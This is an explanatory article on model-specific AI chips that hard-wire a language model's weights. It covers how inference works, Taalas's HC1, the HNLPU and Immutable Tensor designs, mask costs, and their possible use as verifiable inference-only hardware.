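# Model-specific integrated circuits and their use as verifiable inference-only hardware

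## How a language model runs on a chip, and what makes a chip model-specific

A model-specific integrated circuit (MSIC) is a computer chip that runs only one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its manufacturer builds the model's structure and learned numbers into the chip's wiring. An ordinary AI chip loads both from memory, so its owner can quickly switch to a different model. The best-known MSIC is the HC1, a demonstration chip that the Toronto startup Taalas presented in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in July 2024, and by Taalas's own measurements it generates nearly 17,000 tokens a second for a single user (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* puts the B200, one of Nvidia's AI processors, at 353 tokens a second on the same model. Most of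 that gap exists because an ordinary chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each token.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture defines the calculation, including how many layers the model has, how wide each one is and the order of the operations. The weights are the numbers that the chip multiplies by during the calculation. The "8B" in Llama 3.1 8B means that the model has 8 billion weights. In each layer, the chip multiplies a list of numbers representing the text so far by a large table of weights and passes the result to the next layer. Two models with the same architecture but different weights will answer the same question differently.

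Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program measures the error and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced it. The program adjusts all the weights accordingly and moves on to the next piece of text, covering trillions of tokens for a modern model. A chip used for training therefore has to write new weights at every step, and it needs memory for the corrections and the intermediate results used to compute them.

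Inference is the use of a finished model to answer users, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Because inference rarely needs to write weights, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, propose storing them in a kind of flash memory that wears out if written to often. An MSIC goes further and cannot write its weights at all.

Governments might care whether a chip can train models because training creates new capabilities, and anyone with enough chips that can train may produce a model that no authority has examined. If some chips could only run existing models, a government could restrict the use of AI less than its development. Such chips would not prevent harm from the models they run.

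### One token at a time

The chip handles a user's request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. Ma and Patterson liken this phase to training, since both process many tokens in parallel and tend to be limited by the speed of the chip's arithmetic. The second phase, decode, produces the answer. The chip runs through the model's layers from first to last and computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text, and starts again at the first layer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip cannot work on both at once.

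Each of these passes needs the weights, which do not fit on the processor. The fast rewritable memory on the chip, SRAM (static random-access memory), normally takes six transistors to hold one bit. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B has 128 billion bits of weights, which would need about 770 billion transistors. A B200 has a little over 200 billion in total. An ordinary AI system therefore keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. The processor reads the weights of one layer, uses them, and overwrites them with those of the next. By the time it finishes a token, the first layer's weights have been overwritten, so it has to read them again for the next token.

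This puts a ceiling on speed that anyone can work out by hand. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight:

8 billion weights × 2 bytes = 16 GB to read for each token

4.8 TB per second ÷ 16 GB = 300 tokens per second

Nvidia's H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, so one user can get at most about 300 tokens a second from this model, however fast the arithmetic units are. Real systems fall somewhat short of this limit. falkai's *AI baked into silicon* gives around 230 tokens a second for the H200, but does not state the number format.

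Better memory raises the limit on tokens per second, but slowly. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They list the 2026 generation of HBM at about 2 TB a second per stack, with eight stacks on Nvidia's R100. That gives roughly 16 TB a second, or about 1,000 tokens a second by the same calculation.

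The calculation assumes a "dense" model, one that uses all its weights for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights (256 in DeepSeek-V3, by Ma and Patterson's count). Each token passes through only a few of these blocks, so the chip reads a fraction of the weights per token, but the whole model still has to be stored in memory somewhere.

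### Many users at once

Operators of AI services get around part of the problem by batching, in which the processor fetches a layer's weights once and applies them to many users' text before overwriting them. With 32 users in a batch, a single 16 GB read yields 32 tokens, which raises the chip's ceiling from 300 to 9,600 tokens a second. This lowers the cost of each token, but each user still gets at most 300 tokens a second.

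Taalas's comparison of 16,960 tokens a second with 353 is per user, the measure on which a graphics processing unit (GPU), such as the B200 or H200, performs worst. A GPU with a full batch produces many times 353 tokens a second in total. Taalas ran the tests itself, for both the B200 and its own chip, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*.

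Batches cannot grow without limit because the arithmetic units eventually run out of idle time. The key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, may limit them sooner. The cache saves the chip from recomputing the whole conversation for each new token, but the chip has to read it each time, and it grows with every token of input and output. Users share the weights, but each needs a separate cache because their conversations differ.

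Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each stores 8 pairs of 128-number vectors per token in the cache. At 2 bytes a number, that is about 131 kilobytes per token, or roughly 1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. A batch of 32 such conversations needs about 34 GB of cache, twice the size of the weights. The H200 then has to read about 50 GB at each step instead of 16 GB, which lowers the maximum speed per user from 300 tokens a second to just under 100.

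Fixing the weights in the chip does not reduce the traffic to and from the cache. The cache differs for every conversation, so a model with read-only weights still has to write and read it. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), physicists and engineers who favour hard-wired models, make this point in *Physical Foundation Models*. Any chip that runs a present-day language model, including an MSIC, therefore needs some rewritable memory.

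### Smaller numbers and small additions

There are two common techniques that change what the chip has to store, and both come up again and again with hardwired chips.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Rounding the 8 billion weights from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the model from 16 GB to 4 GB and raises the single-user ceiling on the H200 from 300 to 1,200 tokens a second. It also makes the model less accurate, because the rounded weights differ slightly from those that training produced. Taalas describes the model on its HC1 chip as "aggressively quantized, combining 3-bit and 6-bit parameters" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), and kaitchup, in *Taalas HC1*, judges that the rounding clearly hurts the quality of the model's answers.

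The HC1 reaches its speed because its weights are part of the circuit that does the multiplying, so it doesn't have to fetch them from memory. Rounding the weights could not account for this speed alone. At 3 to 6 bits per weight, the model takes up between 3 and 6 GB, and a chip that fetched it from memory 17,000 times a second would need between 51 and 102 TB of bandwidth per second, three to six times what eight stacks of the newest HBM deliver.

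The other technique is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing its main weights. Suppose a layer has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. To adapt the model to legal writing, for example, a developer leaves this table alone and trains two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Multiplied together, they give a correction the same size as the original table, and the chip adds the effect of this correction to the layer's normal output. The two thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. Because an adapter is so small, a chip with fixed weights can keep one in a modest amount of SRAM, and according to The Next Platform, the HC1 does.

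### Transistors, metal and masks

A chip is a slice of silicon with billions of transistors, tiny electrical switches, on its surface. Above them lie several layers of metal wiring, which determine what each transistor connects to and so what the circuit computes. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) prints these layers one after another by shining light through a patterned plate called a photomask, or mask. All chips printed with the same set of masks have the same pattern. If the designer replaces a single mask, the layer it prints changes on every later chip, and the other masks remain usable.

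In most chips, the masks define the circuit and leave the memory empty for software to fill later, but masks can also define what the memory contains. In a mask ROM (read-only memory), the presence or absence of a printed feature permanently sets each bit to one or zero. Taalas's HC1 stores the model's weights in a form of mask ROM, with SRAM beside it for the KV cache and adapters. The Next Platform reports that Taalas changes only two metal layers of the design for a new model.

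Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* points out that the two-layer change helps only with chips that have not yet left the factory. A finished chip cannot be switched to another model, so a customer who wants a different model has to buy other chips.

### The two conditions

The name "model-specific integrated circuit" is recent and its origin is slightly unclear. Techzine credits it to The Register, a technology news site. The Register does use the phrase in the opening of its 6 August 2026 report on the sale of Taalas to the chipmaker AMD, which Autobound (2026) reproduces. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), published the same day, attributes the phrase to Taalas. Taalas calls its products "Hardcore Models" on its website.

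People use the name "model-specific integrated circuit" loosely. Techzine applies it to Taalas's chips, a chip that Google is planning around its Gemini models, and processors that OpenAI and Anthropic may build for language models in general. These chips differ in ways that a regulator would ask about. A usable definition needs two conditions, and a chip must meet both.

1. *Fixed architecture.* The circuits, as they leave the factory, carry out the operations of one particular model, with its number of layers and their sizes. No software that anyone loads later can make them carry out another model's.
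2. *Fixed weights.* The physical structure of the chip, as it leaves the factory, determines the values of the model's main weights. Nothing that the finished chip does can change these values or put others in their place.

Wright and colleagues use nearly the same definition. They describe devices that perform inference for one trained model, with both the algorithm and the parameters (another word for weights) hard-wired, though a small share of the parameters may stay adjustable. The word "main" in the second condition allows for the same exception. The HC1 has SRAM in which its owner can put an adapter, but it would be odd not to call the chip model-specific, since Llama's 8 billion weights remain fixed as the foundry made them. How far an owner could change the model's behavior with that SRAM is a separate and important question.

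A chip can fix a model's architecture or its weights without fixing both. Google dropped a first design with fixed weights in favour of one that fixes parts of the architecture and accepts new weights, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. Wright and colleagues mention the idea of the opposite combination, in which an engineer could connect modules with fixed parameters in a programmable way.

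### Where other chips fall

GPUs meet neither condition. A GPU is a programmable accelerator, a large collection of arithmetic units that run whatever program its owner supplies on whatever weights the owner puts in memory. Techzine places Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium, which are also programmable accelerators, in the same broad class, as hardware for multiplying matrices in general.

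Chips sold for inference are harder to classify, because the label describes their market more than what the hardware can do. Groq, whose technology Nvidia took over for about $20 billion, based its language processing unit on SRAM instead of HBM. This shortens the path between weights and arithmetic, which eases the bottleneck described in the 300-token example. But SRAM is rewritable, so a new model can replace the old one. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM on such chips, so Groq later had to add external memory. Inferentia, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, runs models that customers compile into instructions for the chip. Both products suit inference better than training, but neither has a fixed architecture or fixed weights, so under the definition they belong with GPUs.

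Etched, another startup, went a step further with a chip called Sohu. According to *AI Startup Etched Unveils Transformer ASIC Claiming 20x Speed-up Over NVIDIA H100*, it processes only transformers, the family of architectures to which GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama all belong. Sohu is restricted to that family but not to any one model in it, so it only partly meets the first condition. It fails the second because its weights come from memory. A rule that called Sohu model-specific would cover a chip meant to run most of the world's leading language models.

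Both conditions hold for the HC1. They would also hold for the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU), an unbuilt design that encodes the weights in the routing of its metal wires.

| Chip | Architecture fixed? | Weights fixed? | How the owner changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, TPUs, Trainium | No | No | Loads other software and weights |
| Groq's language processing unit, AWS Inferentia | No | No | Compiles and loads another model |
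| Etched's Sohu | To the transformer family only | No | Loads another transformer |
| Google's Frozen v2 (planned) | In part | No | Loads new weights for the same architecture |
| Taalas's HC1 | Yes | Yes | Buys another chip |
| HNLPU (design only) | Yes | Yes | Buys another chip |

### Hard cases

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip full of small logic blocks whose connections depend on a configuration file. An engineer can configure one to implement a single small model, including its weights. The Next Platform notes that FPGAs have long offered part of this approach, in which data flows through a circuit shaped like the model. While the configuration stays in place, the chip behaves much like an MSIC, and someone who could only send it questions might not be able to tell the two apart. It still fails both conditions, because most FPGAs store the configuration in rewritable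 memory and the owner can quickly load another.

Write-once memory is a borderline case. A company could make chips with a fixed architecture and blank weight storage made of antifuses, tiny connections that a pulse of current permanently closes, and then burn one model into each chip after production. The weights would be almost as hard to change as those in mask ROM, but the chip would fail the second condition, which requires the weights to be fixed when the chip leaves the factory's printing process. There are practical reasons to keep that condition. The masks would reveal the architecture but not the weights, two chips from one wafer could contain different models, and anyone who obtained blank chips could burn in their own weights. Even after the first burning, a pulse can close connections that were left open, unless the designer has blocked further writing. If the manufacturer burned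 in the weights under supervision and disabled the write circuit, a regulator could reasonably treat the chip as equivalent to an MSIC, though it would be relying on the supervision as well as the hardware.

Large models complicate the definition because they do not fit on one chip. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that a model with trillions would take a few tens of the company's chips. Each chip would run only part of the model, so the definition has to apply to the whole set, with each chip fixed to its slice. The server around the chips presumably determines the order in which they pass results to one another, so that part of the architecture would be open to change. An owner could do little with this, since the slices make sense only in one order.

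A manufacturer could also lock a GPU with built-in software that rejects any weights without a valid digital signature, a code that the chip can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If only one model were approved, the GPU would seem like an MSIC to its owner. But it would meet neither condition, because its arithmetic units could still run any model and its memory could still take any weights. Whoever has the key could approve a second model, and whoever finds a flaw in the checking software could load weights without approval. Unlike fixed wiring, the lock lets the manufacturer sign a corrected model and send it to every chip in use. However, confidence in the chip depends on how well someone guards the key and maintains the software for as long as the chip is in service.

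## How weights are fixed in metal instead of stored in memory

Nearly all the arithmetic a language model does with its weights is dot products. To compute a dot product, a chip multiplies each input by its corresponding weight and adds up the results. A layer with a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights computes 4,096 dot products from the same 4,096 inputs, using a different row of the table for each one.

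A GPU reads a model's weights from memory, while a model-specific chip computes the same totals with circuits that already contain them. Designs differ in how they build the weights in. Taalas merges read-only memory with the arithmetic circuits. The HNLPU encodes each weight in the route of a wire, and the Immutable Tensor Architecture, a design for cheap consumer hardware, turns each weight into a small circuit of logic gates. Of these, only Taalas's design exists as a working chip.

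### One dot product, with and without a memory

Take six inputs and six 4-bit weights. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, in this example the whole numbers from −8 to 7.

| Input | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| Product | 12 | −2 | 18 | 10 | −10 | 15 |

A chip with its weights in memory reads the weight 3, multiplies it by the input 4 and keeps the result, 12. It then reads the next weight, −2, multiplies it by the input 1, and continues along the row. After six reads and six multiplications, the total is 43. A GPU handles thousands of these pairs at once but still needs one read and one multiplication for each. Its multipliers must also work for any pair of numbers, because the next model may contain any weight.

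Now suppose that the chip has no memory for weights. It has 16 adders instead, one for each value that a weight can take, and a wire leads each input to the adder for its weight. The inputs 4 and 6 both have the weight 3, so their wires end at the same adder. The chip adds first and multiplies afterwards:

Adder for 3: 4 + 6 = 10, and 10 × 3 = 30

Adder for −2: 1 + 5 = 6, and 6 × −2 = −12

Adder for 5: 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 × 5 = 25

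30 − 12 + 25 = 43

The other 13 adders receive nothing. The total is the same because 3 × 4 + 3 × 6 equals 3 × (4 + 6). This version needs three multiplications instead of six, and would never need more than 16, however long the list of inputs. Each multiplication is also simpler, since each multiplier only ever multiplies by one number.

In this chip, the place where an input's wire ends determines its weight, so the weights are no longer stored as numbers. The third input has the weight 3 only because its wire ends at the adder for 3. Raising that weight to 5, which would make the total 55, would require physically moving the end of the wire to the adder for 5, and software cannot do that.

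The saving depends on quantisation. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, so a chip would need that many adders, and few inputs would share one. With 4-bit weights, a row of thousands must repeat the same 16 values. Ahadi, Modarressi and Daneshtalab (2025) propose AxLLM, an accelerator for quantised models that is not hardwired but also saves work by reusing results when weights repeat.

### How a mask writes a bit

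Taalas starts from mask ROM, which is much older than language models. A mask ROM is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a transistor at each crossing. To read a row, the chip sets all the vertical wires to a high voltage and switches on the transistors in that row. The voltage drops on each vertical wire that is connected to its transistor in that row and stays high on the others, and this pattern of voltages is the stored data.

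The foundry therefore writes a bit by making or omitting a connection. *ROM*, a set of university lecture slides from MSOE, describes two ways to do this. In a via ROM, every cell has a complete transistor, and the bit depends on whether a small vertical metal plug (a via) or similar contact joins it to the wire. In a diffusion ROM, the foundry instead disables the transistor in some cells by leaving out part of it. Changing the data in a via ROM requires a new wiring pattern, but in a diffusion ROM it requires a new pattern in the silicon, which is made at the very start of production.

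According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the history of read-only memory, memories that customers could program themselves replaced mask ROM in prototypes and small production runs in the early 1980s. Mask ROM still suits data that many identical chips share and that no one expects to update. The weights of a popular model could fit that description for a while.

With an ordinary mask ROM, the chip would still have to read each weight out of the grid and carry it to a multiplier, even a nearby one. Taalas claims to have removed this step too.

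### Taalas's circuit

Taalas has kept the exact workings of the HC1 secret, so outside accounts rely on the company's statements, its patent applications and a good deal of guesswork.

Kharya told The Next Platform that the chip pairs a "mask ROM recall fabric", which holds the model and its weights, with an "SRAM recall fabric". Ljubisa Bajic, the company's co-founder and chief executive, said in the same interview that the ROM part uses a single transistor to store four bits and do the related multiplication. He added that the circuit is fully digital and that his engineers laid out much of it by hand.

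The chip's transistor count gives a rough check on Bajic's claim. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and is made in a 6-nanometre process by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. That is between six and seven transistors per weight, counting every transistor on the chip. At six transistors per bit, SRAM for 8 billion 4-bit weights would take 192 billion transistors, more than three times the chip's total. The weights must therefore be held in something much denser than SRAM. But the count does not prove Bajic's claim, because a plain mask ROM with one transistor per bit would need 32 billion transistors for the same weights, which would also fit.

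Patent applications hint at how one transistor could do so much, though companies often apply for patents on circuits they never build. The Next Platform counted 14 filings under Bajic's name. A patent database page, Trea's *Lejla Bajic*, lists four Taalas applications that the US patent office published in 2025. One concerns a read-only memory with several bits per cell. Another, published in July, is titled "Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding". Its abstract describes multiplier circuits that produce a set of outputs, readable cells that store addresses corresponding to weight values, and a selection circuit that picks the output for each address.

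Readers of the filings have developed this into a detailed theory in online discussions, though one of them relied on an AI research tool for the full text. With 4-bit weights, each input has only 16 possible products, so the chip could compute all 16 once and send them along 16 parallel lines. For the input 4 in the example, the lines would carry −32, −28, −24 and so on up to 28. A weight of 3 would be a transistor whose metal connection leads to the line carrying 12. When switched on, the transistor would pass the 12 to the adder.

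If this is right, Bajic's claim is more plausible than it sounds. Choosing one line out of 16 takes four bits of information, so the foundry stores four bits by deciding where to connect the transistor. The transistor selects a product that a shared multiplier has already computed, so it does not need to multiply. In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, each input takes part in 4,096 dot products, all of which could use the same 16 products. The layer would then need 65,536 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

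The theory fits the statements and the abstract, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the HC1 works this way. It is also unclear how the chip would handle its mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, since a 6-bit weight has 64 possible values and would need 64 lines. The designers could have split each 6-bit weight into two 3-bit halves and added the results, but this is also a guess. Sixteen lines would be enough for the standard 4-bit floating-point numbers that Taalas says its second generation will use, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Chat Jimmy a nearly instantaneous AI chatbot*.

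The SRAM that holds the KV cache and adapters is less mysterious. Taalas advertises on its website that its hardwired models support fine-tuning. A fourth application on Trea's list, for an architecture with a "model core and fine-tuning portion", suggests the same division between a fixed part and a small rewritable one.

### Weights as the routes of wires

The HNLPU is based on the routing method in the worked example. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, call their method Metal-Embedding. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* describes their design, which spreads a model over 16 chips. It is designed to run GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, mostly 4-bit.

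The obvious approach would be to give each weight its own small multiplier, which would multiply by that weight and nothing else. Such a multiplier is simpler than a general one, but it still takes more than 200 transistors, including its share of the circuitry for addition. The whole model would need an estimated 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than 200 of the largest chips that a foundry can print. Each chip would contain different weights and so need its own set of masks, at about $30 million a set, which brings the cost of the masks alone to over $6 billion.

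Metal-Embedding removes most of these multipliers. Its basic unit, a "hardwired neuron", computes one dot product. Layers in GPT-oss are 2,880 numbers wide, so a typical neuron receives 2,880 inputs. The neuron has 16 regions, one for each possible weight, and metal wires connect each input to the region for its weight. The neuron adds up the inputs in each region, multiplies each sum by that region's weight and adds the results, so it needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880.

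The adders can also be simple. Inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest, so each adder only has to count ones, which takes a much smaller circuit than adding whole numbers. In the worked example, the adder for 5 receives the inputs 2 and 3, which are 10 and 11 in binary. The lowest digits are 0 and 1, so the adder counts a single one. The next digits are both 1, so it counts two ones, each worth 2. The sum is 1 + 4 = 5.

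A model's weights are spread unevenly across the 16 values, and the spread differs from neuron to neuron. One neuron might have 400 weights of 1 and another only 50. With fixed-size regions, the designers would have to draw each neuron separately. Liu and colleagues instead build every neuron from 106 identical counters with 32 inputs each. The upper wiring assigns counters to regions as needed, so the same blank neuron can take any set of weights. Ninety full counters would handle 2,880 inputs, but each of the 16 regions may leave one counter partly empty, so the design includes 16 more.

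Each chip also has conventional parts around the neurons. The unit that computes attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, looks programmable but is purpose-built. The chip's 320 MB of SRAM holds the KV cache, and HBM beside the chip stores any of the cache that does not fit. The HBM also stores the embedding tables, which convert tokens into the lists of numbers that the layers process. These tables are learned weights too, so a small part of the model stays in rewritable memory. Liu and colleagues list LoRA adapters as future work.

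### What the HNLPU figures rest on

The HNLPU's results all come from design software and simulation, not a finished chip. The team described the circuits in a hardware design language and used commercial software to lay them out for a 5-nanometre process. They estimated power from the layout, and simulated the timing of each chip and the traffic between chips. The layout passed the usual design checks at a clock speed of 1 GHz, and even the busiest part of the wiring was less than 70 per cent full. This is good evidence that the wires fit, but little evidence of how factory defects or variation between transistors would affect the chips. The team leave protection against both to later versions.

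| Prediction | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 15 times the density | A separate constant multiplier for every weight |
| 112 times lower mask cost | The same multiplier design, without shared masks |
| 5,555 times the throughput | One Nvidia H100 at 45 tokens a second |
| 1,047 times the tokens per joule | The same H100 |

The density figure comes from laying out a table of 1,024 by 128 weights in each style. The constant multipliers took 14.3 times the area of the SRAM that would store the same weights, and Metal-Embedding took 0.95 times. Metal-Embedding is therefore 15 times denser than constant multipliers, an impractical design, and about as dense as SRAM. This is still a good result, because the SRAM only stores the weights, while the Metal-Embedding neurons also do the arithmetic.

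The HC1 makes Liu and colleagues' estimate more believable. Taalas fits 8 billion weights on 815 square millimetres, or about 10 million per square millimetre. Liu and colleagues expect to fit 120 billion on 13,232 square millimetres, or about 9 million per square millimetre. The circuits and manufacturing processes differ, but the predicted density is no higher than a real chip has already reached.

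The throughput figure, a 5,555-fold gain over the H100, is much weaker. The HNLPU's 249,960 tokens a second is a total for up to 216 simultaneous conversations, each at a different stage in the layers, so with 216 users each gets about 1,160 tokens a second. Liu and colleagues measured the H100 at 45 tokens a second, with settings they say they tuned for throughput, but they do not give the number of users. If 45 is the speed for one user, the fair ratio is about 26.

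If 45 tokens a second is the total for a full batch, it is implausibly low. GPT-oss is a mixture of experts and uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token. Even at 16 bits per weight, that is 10 GB to read per token, so the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second would allow 335 tokens a second for a single user. A batch of many users should produce far more. The comparison is also between 16 large chips and one.

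The energy figure has the same flaw, since it divides the H100 server's 1.3 kilowatts by the same 45 tokens. If a well-run H100 produced ten times as many tokens at that power, both ratios would fall tenfold. The HNLPU would still have a large advantage, which is reasonable to expect because it never fetches its main weights, but the headline numbers are not a good guide to how large that advantage is.

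### Weights as constants in logic

A third design uses a separate circuit for each weight, an approach Liu and colleagues decided against. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes putting small models on cheap 28-nanometre chips that a user could plug into a laptop like a game cartridge.

Multiplying a binary number by a power of two only shifts its digits left or right, which a chip can do by connecting the wires one or more places over, without any gates. To multiply by 0.375, which is 1/4 + 1/8, the circuit shifts the input two places, shifts another copy three places, and adds them. By Li's count, this takes 16 gates, compared with about 250 for a general multiplier. Subtraction saves more gates. Multiplying by 7 takes two additions as 4 + 2 + 1, but only one subtraction as 8 − 1. Weights close to zero need no circuit, because the design software rounds them to zero and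 deletes their multipliers. Li expects this to remove 15 to 25 per cent of the weights in a typical quantised model.

The chip has no SRAM or other memory that a program can address. The KV cache stays in the laptop, whose processor computes attention and picks the next token. For each layer, the chip sends newly computed vectors to the laptop and waits for the attention result. Li puts the traffic at 832 KB per token for Llama 2 7B. That figure seems to leave out the query vector, which the laptop also needs and which would raise the total to nearly 1.1 MB. An ordinary laptop connection can easily carry either amount. The bottleneck is the laptop's processor, and Li expects 10 to 20 tokens a second unless the laptop has a dedicated AI processor for attention.

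Li's evidence is an analytical model written in Python and a small FPGA test. The model estimates that a hardwired multiply-and-add unit needs 243 gates and a general one needs 1,180, a 4.85-fold reduction. On the FPGA, hardwired multipliers used 1.81 times fewer logic blocks, and Li treats this lower figure as the validated one.

The model also predicts 50 times less energy per multiplication than a GPU uses. It assumes that the GPU uses 160 picojoules to fetch each weight and then uses the weight only once, which is reasonable for a laptop with one user. In a data centre with 32 users in a batch, the same fetch would be shared across 32 multiplications, or 5 picojoules each, and the advantage would shrink to about 11 times.

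A more serious problem is the size of the chip. Li estimates that Llama 2 7B would fit on eight small chips with a total area of 3,680 square millimetres, or 7,885 if the wiring takes more room. These estimates treat each weight as four bits of ROM, but the design calls for a separate arithmetic circuit for every weight. At 243 gates per circuit, 7 billion weights need 1.7 trillion gates, or nearly 7 trillion transistors at four per gate, compared with 53 billion in the HC1. Scaled to 7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues' estimate for constant multipliers comes to about 10,000 square millimetres, in a process that packs transistors much more tightly than Li's. The gate count and the chip area cannot both be right, so either the chips are far larger than Li estimates or many weights have to share arithmetic circuits, which would require storing the weights in ROM.

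### Analogue devices

All of these designs are digital and compute exact results for the rounded weights. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright and colleagues consider longer-term devices that use physical processes to do the calculation. For example, a grid of fixed resistors can compute dot products, with voltages as inputs and conductances as weights. Each resistor multiplies its input by its weight without any gates, because the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, which gives the sum.

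Analogue devices are less precise than digital ones because no two manufactured resistors are exactly alike and noise disturbs every measurement. Each copy of a device would therefore run a slightly different model. Analogue hardware at the scale of a present-day language model is still only a proposal.

### Which masks change with the model

A foundry builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors, then the finest wires, then progressively thicker ones. If the weights affect only some of the wiring, the masks for everything else can stay the same from one model to the next.

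This works only if the shared part can accommodate any weights. In a via ROM, every cell has a transistor, whether or not it is connected for the current model. In the HNLPU, every neuron has spare counters. Some of this silicon goes unused in any given chip, but the shared part doesn't have to be redrawn for each model. The chip industry has long made the same tradeoff with gate arrays, in which a foundry prepares wafers of unconnected gates and adds the wiring for each customer later.

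The choice of layers also affects cost. In a 5-nanometre process, the foundry prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Liu and colleagues put the price of an EUV mask at five to eight times that of an ordinary one. They therefore place the weights in metal layers 8 to 11, where the wires are thick enough to print with ordinary masks. Each HNLPU chip needs 70 masks, and all 16 chips share 60 of them.

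Their cost estimates make it possible to work out what each part contributes:

Sixteen complete mask sets: 16 × $30 million = $480 million

With shared masks: about $65 million

New weights only: about $37 million

The last figure covers the ten changing masks for each of the 16 chips, or about $2.3 million per chip. The remaining $28 million is for the 60 shared masks, which the team would buy only once. Sharing cuts the mask cost by a factor of 7.4. Multiplying this by the 15-fold gain in density gives the claimed factor of 112.

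Because the upper layers come last, the foundry can also save time by producing wafers up to the seventh metal layer in advance, storing them, and finishing them when the new weights arrive.

Taalas changes even fewer layers, only two metal layers per model, and The Next Platform reports that the company can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. Taalas has not said which two layers it changes, but the outside readers of its patents place them near the top. Two layers may also require more than two masks. The HNLPU needs ten masks for four metal layers, because the vias between layers also need masks and a fine pattern can take several.

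The two metal layers that Taalas changes are a substantial share of a chip's wiring but a small share of its masks. Advanced chips usually have between ten and twenty metal layers, and none has 100. Press coverage of hardwired chips sometimes mentions about 100 layers, but that figure is plausible only as a count of all the patterned steps in production, most of which form the transistors and the connections between layers. For example, GF180MCU PDK's *Mask Layer Numbering*, a published mask list for an older 180-nanometre process, has a separate mask for each of up to six metal layers, and further masks for the vias between them.

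A new model also has to fit the shared base. The HNLPU's cheaper update covers new weights for the same architecture, and Liu and colleagues leave changes to the model's dimensions for later work. Taalas makes a broader claim, reported by The Next Platform, that changing the two layers is enough to adapt the chip to an entirely different model. The outside readers suggest that these layers might also set the path of data through the chip, but the new model would still be limited to the number of weights and amount of SRAM that the base provides.

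Li's design gains little from shared masks. When a weight changes from 7 to 5, its circuit needs an adder instead of a subtractor, and a weight that changes to zero needs no circuit. The transistors would therefore differ from model to model, so each new model would probably need a full set of masks, unless Li used a gate array and accepted a larger chip.

The designs also leave different parts of the model, and of the work around it, in memory that someone can rewrite.

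| Design | What sets a weight | Fixed at manufacture | Rewritable | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | A connection in the mask ROM | The main weights of Llama 3.1 8B | SRAM for the KV cache and adapters | Working chip |
| HNLPU | The route of a wire in metal layers 8 to 11 | The weights in GPT-oss 120B's layers | SRAM and HBM for the KV cache; embedding tables in HBM | Layout and simulation |
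| Immutable Tensor Architecture | A circuit of shifts and additions | The weights in the model's layers | Nothing on the chip; KV cache, attention and choice of tokens on the host computer | Analytical model and FPGA test |
| Physical foundation models | The structure of the device | Nearly all the weights | A small share of the weights, if the designer allows it | Proposal |

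## What has been built and sold, and when it pays

Taalas calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator and launched it without a price. Developers could try it through a public chatbot or apply to use it over the internet, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The measured figures for MSICs so far come from this one chip, which runs one small and fairly old model, and Taalas supplied most of them.

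A team of 24 built the HC1 for $30 million, which heise online considers very little for a chip with 53 billion transistors. Taalas had raised more than $200 million by then. Bajic told The Next Platform that each card draws about 200 watts and a ten-card server draws 2,500 watts. The cards need neither HBM nor liquid cooling.

### How fast the HC1 is

Press reports put the HC1's speed lead at 73-fold, 48-fold or nearly tenfold, depending on which chip they compare it with. All three figures are based on Taalas's own measurement of about 17,000 tokens a second for one user.

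| Hardware | Tokens a second per user, Llama 3.1 8B | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 230 | Nvidia's baseline data, according to heise online |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | Taalas's own test, in Techzine |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, in heise online |
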